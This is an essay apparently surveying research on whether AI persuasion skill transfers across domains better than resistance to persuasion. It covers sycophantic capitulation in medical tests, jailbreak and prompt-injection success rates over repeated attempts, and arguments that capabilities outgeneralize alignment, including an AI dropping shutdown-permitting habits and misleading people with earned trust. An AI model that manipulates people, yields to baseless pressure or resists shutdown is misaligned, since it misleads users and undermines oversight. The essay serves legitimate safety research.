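# Why skill at influencing others may generalize better than resistance to being influenced

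## The two claims and what would count as evidence for them

A language model can be the persuader, trying to change what a person or another model believes, says or does, or it can be the target of such an attempt. One suspicion in AI safety research is that learning to persuade may make a model more persuasive on any subject, while learning to resist persuasion may help it only on the subjects, and against the tactics, that it met in training. If so, the ability of AI systems to influence people and each other will grow faster than anyone can train models to resist it.

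Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, show the kind of contrast that leads people to suspect that skill at influencing others generalizes better than resistance to being influenced. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used it as one of six AI persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The AI side moved opinions further than human persuaders did on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it beat a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, asked the same model yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, then had a simulated user object four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open doubt about the AI's credibility. After the fourth objection, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 35% of its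 original answers, and Gemini models kept their correct answers less often than their wrong ones. On open-ended diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 92% of its answers after the same four objections.

Newer models resist influence better, but they can still be swayed. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. Across the nine models, the patient's false diagnosis became the model's leading one in 23% of conversations. When the false diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one, the rate was 11% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of Anthropic and OpenAI. When the patient simply disagreed without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average.

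*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Five open-weight models reversed 7% of their correct medical answers after a challenge, with individual models ranging from 0.4% to 14%. Part of the gap arises because Kim and colleagues counted any change over four rounds, including a retreat from "yes" to "maybe", whereas Ping and colleagues counted only a move toward the user's false claim in a single round.

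These studies don't yet test the suspicion that skill at influencing others generalizes better than resistance to being influenced. They measure how well finished models perform in each role, not how well a skill transfers outside the domain (the subject area or type of task) where the model learned it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could be a weak target on biomedical questions just because nobody trained it to resist influence there, and resistance training might have transferred very well if somebody had tried it.

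The suspicion that influence skill generalizes better than resistance combines two claims. The first is that influence skill transfers, so training a model to persuade in some domains makes it more persuasive in domains absent from the training. The second is that resistance needs training domain by domain, so teaching a model to resist persuasion on medical questions does little to help it resist persuasion about investments. Either claim could be true without the other, and then there would be no asymmetry. If both skills transfer well, the first claim is true, but a developer could train resistance once and have it work in every domain. If neither transfers, the second claim is true, but persuasion skill is as narrow as resistance. Showing the asymmetry therefore takes evidence for both claims, and a study of jailbreaks or of opinion change usually provides evidence for only one.

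The broader worry that persuasion will outpace the defences against it goes back to December 2018, when Wei Dai published *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. In *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, November 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo expected defences to improve too and the balance to shift only modestly. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021), Beth Barnes estimated the threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of standard alignment failure. All three wrote mainly about people as targets.

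### Influence, resistance and how to score them

Influence skill is the ability to change what another person or model believes, says or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how they work. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance through deception or false urgency. The study also separates propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, meaning whether beliefs or actions change. Influence skill concerns efficacy, so counting manipulative sentences in a transcript does not measure it. A shift in opinion also does not show which kind of influence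 produced it. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large effects.

Resistance means keeping a correct belief, a rule or a resource under pressure that offers no good reason to give it up. Examples might be a correct diagnosis, a ban on explaining how to make a weapon, or a sum of money that the model controls. A jailbreak is an input that attacks a rule by getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which an attack works within a stated number of attempts.

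A raw success rate depends on the opponent. A persuader that wins 60% of its contests against gullible targets may be worse than one that wins 40% against stubborn ones. Some studies therefore borrow the Elo rating from chess, a score computed from wins and losses in which the gap between two players predicts the result between them. If the persuader has rating $R_P$ and the target $R_T$, the persuader's expected score is

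$$E_P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_T - R_P)/400}}$$

With equal ratings this gives 0.5. A persuader rated 200 points above its target should win about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above it about 91%. After each contest the persuader's rating changes by $K(S - E_P)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the constant $K$ sets the step size. With $K = 32$, a persuader rated 200 points above its target would drop about 24 points after a loss and gain about 8 after a win.

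Elo is attractive for comparing the two roles because the same model can have two ratings, one as persuader and one as target. But only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every player's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. A rating also summarizes the contests used to calculate it. If those were all about medicine, the formula predicts medical contests, and whether it also predicts contests about investments is itself a question of transfer.

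### Why refusing everything does not count

A model could score perfectly on every test described so far by never changing its mind, even when given good reasons. This blanket refusal looks like resistance on any test that contains only bad reasons, but it would make the model a poor assistant to a doctor, since real patients and colleagues are sometimes right.

Kim and colleagues measure what they call Resistance, the share of cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer by a given turn. A model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score, whether those answers are right or wrong. The researchers therefore also split the results by whether the first answer was correct. By the fourth objection, GPT-5 had dropped 88% of its correct answers on the biomedical questions but only 68% of its wrong ones, so on these questions it was more resistant when it was wrong.

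*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests conviction and flexibility separately. It defines conviction as sticking to a correct answer, or to a correct "none of the above", while wrong alternatives arrive one per turn, and flexibility as switching to the right answer when it appears. To measure flexibility, Guo and colleagues first let the model reject a wrong option by choosing "none of the above", then offered it either the right answer or another wrong one on the next turn. Many of the 17 models switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, up to 50%. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching, and it would have looked like flexibility in a test that offered only right answers.

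A test of resistance needs both good and bad suggestions. Let $k$ be the share of bad suggestions that a target rejects and $c$ the share of good suggestions that it accepts. A target that rejects everything has $k = 1$ and $c = 0$, one that accepts everything has $k = 0$ and $c = 1$, and one that accepts half of all suggestions at random has 0.5 for each. The quantity $k + c - 1$ is zero for all three, and it reaches 1 only for a target that always tells good reasons from bad ones. Training that raises $k$ and lowers $c$ by the same amount leaves this quantity unchanged, so it hasn't made the model any better at telling them apart.

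Even within medicine, a model's conviction depends on the answer it has to defend. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the options for a set of difficult published cases one at a time instead of all at once, its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but its rate of correctly sticking with "none of the above" fell by 29.5 points.

### New domains, new opponents, new tactics

Transfer means improvement on something that was absent from training, and three different things can be absent.

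Both claims are mainly about transfer to a new domain, as when a model trained to argue about vaccines has to argue about pensions.

The opponent can change while the subject stays the same. A persuader that practised on one language model may face a different model or a person, and a target that learned to resist a weak persuader may face a strong one. A jailbreak that was found on one model and also works on another has transferred to a new opponent, but it may still work only for the forbidden request it was written for.

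The tactic can also be new. A target that has learned to discount fake credentials may still fall for an invented deadline. The matching test for a persuader is to rule out the approach it practised and see whether it finds another.

Studies of existing models give mixed evidence on how much the choice of tactic matters. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulates patients who press for care in an emergency department, found a general susceptibility to pressure rather than a weakness to particular tactics, and two of its models never gave in. If the weakness is general, one fix might work against many tactics. But Manoranjan and colleagues found large differences. When a patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors, models adopted the false diagnosis 43% of the time, compared with 13% to 22% for the other patient types who named a disease. Ping and colleagues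 found that the effect of citing multiple fabricated sources depended on timing. It raised the rate of giving in from 2.0% to 3.1% when the false claim came with the opening question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the user produced the sources after the model had answered. A defence tuned to fake citations in opening questions could easily miss failures later in the conversation. None of these studies trained a model against one tactic and tested it on another, so they are only indirect evidence on whether resistance transfers between tactics.

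### The ideal experiment

A direct test of the two claims would train two copies of the same model. One copy would learn to persuade on questions from domain A, such as medicine, and the other would be trained as a target on the same questions, with a comparable amount of training. Researchers would then test both copies on new questions from A and on questions from domain B, such as investment choices, which neither copy saw in training. The opponents and their tactics would stay the same in A and B, so that only the domain changes. Further rounds could vary the opponents and the tactics one at a time.

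The medical studies suggest scoring the target only on questions that it answers correctly before any pressure, as Ping and colleagues did in their follow-up challenges. Otherwise, wrong answers due to ignorance may be counted as giving in. The studies also suggest including conversations with a neutral follow-up question, because some models change their answers without any pressure. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 19.5% of its highest-confidence diagnoses when the patient had only asked for clarification.

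The experiment also needs a third copy that studies the facts of domain A but practises no arguments. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version of the same base model with extra medical training. When given a plausible wrong diagnosis, the general model changed its leading answer in 79% of conversations, and the medical model did so in 48%. Medical training alone seems to increase resistance in medicine a good deal, and there is no reason to expect that part of the gain to appear in finance.

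With those controls in place, the result for each role is the improvement in B divided by the improvement in A. The figures below are invented.

| | A, before training | A, after | B, before training | B, after | Share of the gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader: successful attempts | 30% | 50% | 30% | 44% | 14/20 = 0.7 |
| Target: errors under pressure | 60% | 20% | 60% | 52% | 8/40 = 0.2 |

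With these numbers, both claims roughly hold. Most of the persuader's gain in medicine carries over to investments, while most of the target's does not. Resistance was the easier skill to train in medicine, where errors fell by 40 points while persuasion success rose by only 20. But the asymmetry is about how much of a gain transfers, and a skill can be easy to train and still transfer poorly. If the target's errors in investments had fallen to 32%, its ratio would also have been 0.7, and the second claim would have failed while the first still held.

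The ratio is unstable when the gain in A is small, because a point or two of noise can double it. It also depends on the scale when the starting levels differ. Suppose errors in B had started at 30% and fallen to 26%. In percentage points, the transfer is 4/40, or 0.1. In proportional terms, errors fell by two thirds in A and by about 13% in B, so the transfer is 0.2. Neither scale is the correct one, so a careful study would report both.

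A target copy that learned to reject every suggestion could appear to refute the second claim. Its errors under pressure might fall from 60% to 5% in both medicine and investments, a transfer ratio of 1.0. But if its acceptance of valid corrections also fell from 70% to 10% in both domains, then it carried over a habit of refusing.

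## Why resisting could be harder to learn than influencing

Four arguments suggest how the ideal experiment might turn out. They draw on computer security, the feedback that persuaders and targets get in training, the skills that persuasion shares with everything else a language model does, and a dispute about how AI systems generalize. All four suggest that resistance is harder than influence, but that alone is no reason to expect resistance to transfer worse.

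### One success against every attempt

People who work in computer security often say that an attacker needs to find only one hole, while the defender has to close them all. The same reasoning applies to persuasion. A persuader can try many approaches and succeeds if any one of them works, however many the target has already resisted. So even a target that resists almost every attempt will probably lose to a persistent persuader.

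If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 50$, this comes to about 64%, so a target that resists 98% of attempts will more often than not give in at least once to a persuader with 50 tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the same formula but note that it may not fit attackers who adapt to the defence, or test cases that differ in difficulty. For example, suppose an attack works 4% of the time on half of the cases and never on the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 44% of cases instead of 64%, and further attempts can never raise that above 50%.

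Real jailbreak data look more like this mixture than like the simple formula. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average success rate over all requests rose more slowly, with $-\log(\text{average success rate})$ after $k$ attempts shrinking roughly as $ak^{-b}$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. This happened because each attempt had only a tiny chance of working on a small group of requests, which remained unbroken long after the others had been jailbroken. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had no such group, so its average rose faster, and attackers succeeded on every request within their budget of attempts.

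Ignoring this can cause large errors. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

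Measurement errors also accumulate over many attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If an automated judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, it has a 39% chance of reporting at least one success in 50 harmless answers.

An attacker can also choose where to attack. Suppose a target has been trained to resist influence in nine domains but not in a tenth, and attempts succeed 1% of the time in each trained domain and 40% of the time in the untrained one. The average success rate across the ten domains is only 4.9%, but an attacker who knows which domain is untrained can succeed 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know can try each domain once, with a $1 - 0.99^9 \times 0.6$, or about 45%, chance of succeeding at least once.

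A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely between settings. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The cause is unclear from these figures. The model may have had less training for graphical interfaces, or such interfaces may be harder to defend.

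But the one-against-all argument is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that resistance is harder to learn. Even if resistance training had transferred perfectly in the ten-domain example, so that only 1% of attempts succeeded in every domain, an attacker with 100 attempts would still get through 63% of the time. One untrained domain is dangerous because an attacker needs only one success, but that is no reason to expect that training in nine domains would fail to improve resistance in the tenth.

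In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson made a version of this argument that applies more directly to learning. He imagined a program with a million bugs, an attacker who finds one of them in a year, and a far richer defender who finds 100,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. If each lesson in resistance training likewise repairs one weakness, a developer will never finish. But Anderson also noted that one fix may remove many bugs, as when a new compiler eliminates every instance of a common memory error. Counting attempts can't settle whether resistance training is more like patching single bugs or changing the compiler, which is again the question of transfer.

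Alex Gaynor rejects the premise that defenders have to be perfect. In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), he argues that defenders win when an attack takes more resources than it is worth, and that monitoring can force the attacker to be perfect, because one mistake may give the attack away. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and locks the attacker out for good. Then the attacker's overall chance of success is $0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1)$, about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't keep an attacker out by itself, but the company running it can close accounts.

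A persuader may also have to succeed every time. If a persuader needs all twelve members of a jury and has an independent 90% chance with each, it wins over the whole jury only 28% of the time. Similarly, for influence skill to work on any topic and any audience, it has to work in a long list of cases. Comparing a persuader's best result with a target's worst would assume the asymmetry being tested, so a fair test has to use averages for both or worst cases for both.

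### Rewards for whatever works

A better reason to expect a difference in learning is the feedback each role gets in training. Suppose a developer trains a persuader with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward is 1 if the target changes its answer and 0 otherwise. The persuader may find that a good analogy, flattery or an invented deadline works, and training strengthens each of these tactics even if nobody thought of it in advance. But a target trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns only from those attacks.

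More formally, let $x$ be a topic and audience drawn from a training set $Q$, and let $m$ be a message. The two kinds of training then solve different problems:

$$\text{Persuader:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\; m\sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\text{success}(m,x)\big]$$

$$\text{Target:}\quad \min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\big[\text{error}_\phi(m)\big]$$

The persuader $\pi_\theta$ writes its own messages, so its training is a search through possible tactics. The target trains on messages from a set $D$ that the developer chose. It never trains on attacks outside $D$, so its response to them depends entirely on how well it generalizes from the messages in $D$.

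The persuader's reward is also cheap to measure. Beth Barnes calculated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they could report their opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out that language models had made it cheap to measure subtle things such as a user's ideology, so developers could train systems to change them. He expected AIs to be easier targets than people in one respect, because an attacker who steals a copy of a model can experiment on it until some input works. Barnes cautioned that what people say just after a conversation may differ from what they believe a month later, so a persuader trained on immediate answers may learn to produce changes that don't last.

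A developer can reward the persuader knowing only whether the target changed its mind, but to reward the target properly, the developer has to know whether it should have. If every message in $D$ offers bad reasons, the training rewards blanket refusal, which transfers to any domain because it takes no knowledge of the domain. So $D$ has to include good suggestions too, and someone has to label them correctly, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for foreign policy. Resistance training might therefore have to proceed domain by domain, because developers can do it well only where they can check the answers. A target trained on arithmetic might still learn something useful for foreign policy.

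One problem with the training-signal argument for the asymmetry is that $D$ doesn't have to be fixed. A developer can train the target against a persuader that is learning at the same time, so that the target keeps meeting whatever tactics currently work. This may take much more training data, since theorists have proved for some simple classification problems that learning to withstand adversarial changes takes many more examples than learning the task alone. But it can still produce resistance that transfers.

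The other, seemingly more serious problem is that $Q$ limits the persuader just as $D$ limits the target. A persuader that practises only on vaccines gets no reward for a good argument about pensions. Its training explores many tactics, but only on the topics and audiences in $Q$, and some of what it learns may work only on the particular model it practised on. So the training signal gives a reason to expect persuaders to find tactics that targets have never seen, but a reason to expect transfer to new domains only if those tactics don't depend on the subject.

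### Skills that ordinary training already improves

Many persuasion tactics probably don't depend on the subject. Persuasion draws on general knowledge, fluent writing and an idea of what the audience believes and wants. Ordinary training improves all of these across many subjects, even when it isn't aimed at persuasion. A model may therefore start persuasion training with most of what it needs, and mainly learn when to use it. If so, what it learns in one domain should help in others.

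Barnes guessed that persuading most people depends more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared group membership than on long, careful argument. Language models imitate these well. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes other means of persuasion that work on almost any subject, such as a record of useful advice, authority, the agreement of other people, and framing a request as good for the listener. Its main example is a politician whose AI adviser has been right about an infrastructure bill and later falsely claims that a human adviser is disloyal. The trust the AI earned in one domain helps it persuade in another, even though being right about infrastructure is no evidence about anyone's loyalty.

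But better general abilities should help targets too. A model that knows more medicine can more easily reject a wrong diagnosis, as MedGemma did. A model that understands audiences should also be able to consider what a persuader stands to gain. The 2026 essay on misaligned AIs ranks general truth-seeking, meaning active suspicion and the effort to check claims, as the hardest thing for a persuader to exploit, but predicts that most government officials won't make that effort. Barnes notes that evolution probably favoured both manipulating others and avoiding manipulation, so there should be few easy ways to manipulate a person. Language models did not evolve this way, though they learn from human writing.

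Broad skill from ordinary training raises a persuader's starting scores in both medicine and investments. Transfer is how much of the gain from practising on medicine would also appear in investments, and starting scores don't measure that.

The shared-skills argument supports an asymmetry only if something stops targets from using the same abilities as well as persuaders do. A tendency to agree could do this. The models that Ping and colleagues challenged sometimes gave up answers they had just got right, so more knowledge might not have helped. *Risks from AI persuasion* warned that training on naive customer feedback would tend to create systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such training could make a model easier to influence while leaving its persuasive skills intact, or even improving its rapport with an audience. The asymmetry would then come from what developers chose to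 reward, and they could shrink it by rewarding something else.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The suspicion about persuasion resembles a broader claim about AI systems. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that at some point an AI's capabilities would start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but that its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, would not extend as far.

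Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into from many directions. A system can have these capabilities whatever its goals are, and no comparable well pulls it towards the goals its developers intended. Once the system is capable enough, habits such as letting people shut it down also get in the way of its goals, so it has a reason to drop those habits. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and humans became clever enough to reach the Moon, but they never made having descendants their overriding goal, and they invented condoms.

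*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, argues that a model can correct false beliefs more easily than bad desires. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the simulation fails, which gives the model a reason to look for the error. If it has instead learned a desire to make people depend on it, no calculation fails, and the model will judge that desire by its other desires. The essay also argues that general ability improves performance under almost any training objective, including a badly designed one, whereas good values improve it only if the objective rewards exactly the right thing.

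Beren Millidge argued the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His central reason is that judging is easier than doing, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are often small additions to a much larger network and still work well. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but a system trying to achieve something has to handle its uncertainty much more precisely.

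Millidge's reasoning implies that resistance should be the easier skill, because the persuader has to produce an argument and the target only has to judge it. But two of his points weaken when somebody is trying to fool the judge. His suggestion of assuming that anything uncertain is bad amounts to blanket refusal. He also concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that another model could find by optimizing directly against it, particularly if the other model is much more powerful. A persuader that practises against a target is optimizing against it in this way. A judge that is right about 99% of ordinary arguments may still be wrong about the one that a persuader picked because it fooled the judge.

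Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay involved at every step, they can clarify what they want whenever a new option appears, and an AI's motivation to be helpful can guide it through many situations. If the AI keeps discovering new ideas and options on its own, it will face situations its training never covered, and it may not keep its original motives in them. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. A persuader could deliberately cause the same problem by steering a conversation into a situation that the target's training didn't cover.

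In this dispute, skill at influencing others is clearly a capability, but resistance is partly a capability and partly a matter of alignment. Keeping a correct diagnosis under pressure takes medical judgement, and bad medical judgement gets corrected when treatments fail. By Soares's reasoning, that part of resistance should generalize well. But a model that breaks a rule against explaining how to build a weapon hasn't made a false prediction, and nothing in its experience corrects it. The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is therefore a better reason to expect a gap between influence and resistance when resisting means keeping a rule than when it means keeping a correct belief. Jailbreak researchers describe a version of this problem as mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover.

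Some recent evidence goes against the pessimistic view that good behaviour has to be trained one domain at a time. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering deception, harmful advice and similar failures than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model also improved on tests of deception and cheating outside health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health.

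The OpenAI results would probably not change Soares's mind. He expected models to improve on alignment tests before their capabilities generalized far enough to cause trouble, and he wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. His prediction is about more capable systems than those in the study, so the results are stronger evidence against a domain-by-domain account of current models than against his forecast.

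Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested resistance more directly, with prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. These prompts damaged the trained model's health answers less than the comparison model's, while prompts asking for helpful behaviour improved both models about equally. That is a good sign that the training had not just taught the model to ignore instructions. But the full training mix included health conversations, so the test did not measure resistance in a domain left out of training.

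## Whether skill at persuading people carries over to new topics and tasks

Most of the evidence on influence skill comes from experiments in which an AI talks to people. The skill could carry over from one topic to another, from changing opinions to getting people to act, and from paid experiments to everyday chatbot use. The evidence is strongest for carryover between topics and weakest for carryover to everyday use. Even between topics, the evidence is mostly indirect, because the large experiments did not train a persuader on some topics and test it on others.

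### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest test of persuasion training. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

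One training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points to the effect of open-weight Llama models on opinions, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The other method used a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points for the Llama models. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. For leading commercial models the average gain was 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

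The training and test conversations drew on the same pool of issues, so the study had a very broad domain A but lacked the ideal experiment's domain B. But 56,283 conversations spread over 707 issues is only about 80 per issue. That is probably too few to learn which arguments work on each one, so the reward model must have relied largely on general features of persuasive replies. One such feature was the number of factual claims, which rose by 1.15 per conversation when the reward model chose the replies. Most of the gain would therefore probably have appeared on other British political issues too, though it is much less clear whether it would have appeared in medicine or sales.

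A smaller experiment found the opposite result for fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political and social questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text, and then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. The fine-tuning produced 0.30 standard deviations more opinion change than the conspiracy training alone. A third stage, which trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, added 0.03, again indistinguishable from zero.

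The training arguments came from a dataset published by Anthropic and the test questions from another group's debate experiment, so this study comes closest to testing new topics, though the two sets may overlap in subject. Two features of the study weaken the result somewhat. The comparison model had last been trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may be a return to ordinary argumentative writing. The researchers also chose questions on which opinions had moved easily before. Differences in the models' earlier training may also explain the conflicting results on fine-tuning, since the Llama models in the 707-issue experiments had already learned from 100,000 ordinary conversations and perhaps had less to gain from imitation.

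In the 707-issue experiments, training that wasn't aimed at persuasion, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had a larger effect than either targeted method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in OpenAI's later training stages, since they believe the two versions are equal in scale. They also estimate that ten times as much computation in initial training adds about 1.6 points, although they found no reliable effect of scale among commercial models alone. This fits the argument that persuasion depends on skills that ordinary training improves. If so, developers will keep making models more persuasive on many topics without trying to.

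### One persuader, many topics

The comparison with elite debaters tests breadth more directly. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI models instructions but no persuasion training. The debaters had the advantage of voting on which positions they expected to argue best, doing about eight hours of paid research and practising on real listeners. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on average. They beat ordinary people recruited online by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. Their lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, divided by traits such as age, politics and personality.

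In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

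So a single model could argue well for either side of a topic that a stranger had just picked. The listeners were easy to persuade, because Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who hadn't made up their minds. When a second conversation rebutted the first model's false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

The effects differed widely across theories. In the four experiments combined, the gap between arguing for and arguing against was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. The effects also varied between people, from 17.5 points in the least movable quarter to 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less.

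### Uneven success may mean uneven resistance

Google DeepMind's study of manipulation looks like stronger evidence against transfer. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro was the persuader in all of them. In the policy experiments, it argued for or against a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, it tried to change how people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, it promoted one of two invented supplements. A control group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model.

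The table covers people who initially opposed the position they heard argued, in the version where the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The odds ratio is the odds of changing sides after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards, so a ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Domain | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after the model | Odds ratio |
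|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |

The model was weakest in health by odds ratio, but only because the cards there were so effective. A larger share of people still changed sides in health than in policy. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views in finance or the summaries of search results in policy.

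The model may also have argued less well about health. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety restrictions on health made the conversations stiffer. When the model had a side to promote but no instructions to manipulate, it changed slightly fewer minds about supplements than the cards did. If its safeguards held it back, the model may have considerable persuasive skill that the experiment didn't measure.

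Even with identical cards and no safeguards, a persuader's success could vary between domains because people resist more in some than in others. For example, a persuader might have the same Elo rating for health and investments. If people's resistance equaled that rating in health but was 200 points lower in investments, the persuader would win 50% of its contests about health and 76% of those about investments.

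One way around this is to have two persuaders address the same audience, so that the audience's resistance affects both. The debater study did this, and the AI side led on every issue. Some of the variation in its lead may reflect how far people's views could still shift, since the lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed at the start and 3.7 among people who already mostly agreed. I think this comparison is stronger evidence on whether persuasive skill is general than the DeepMind odds ratios, though all ten issues were about British politics.

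The differences between countries are even harder to interpret. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their existing views less often on policy and health, but were more willing to sign petitions, donate or give up money for a supplement. These comparisons appear to pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country change their answers or take such actions, whether or not they talked to the model.

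### Supplying information fast

The best-supported explanation for why the same model does well on so many topics is that it produces relevant claims faster than a person can. In the 707-issue experiments, the most effective of eight instructions told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own views before arguing) and recasting the position in terms of the listener's moral values.

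Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.43 points on average, even when the model had details of the listener's politics and background. A persuader can therefore do nearly as well without knowing much about the people it is trying to persuade.

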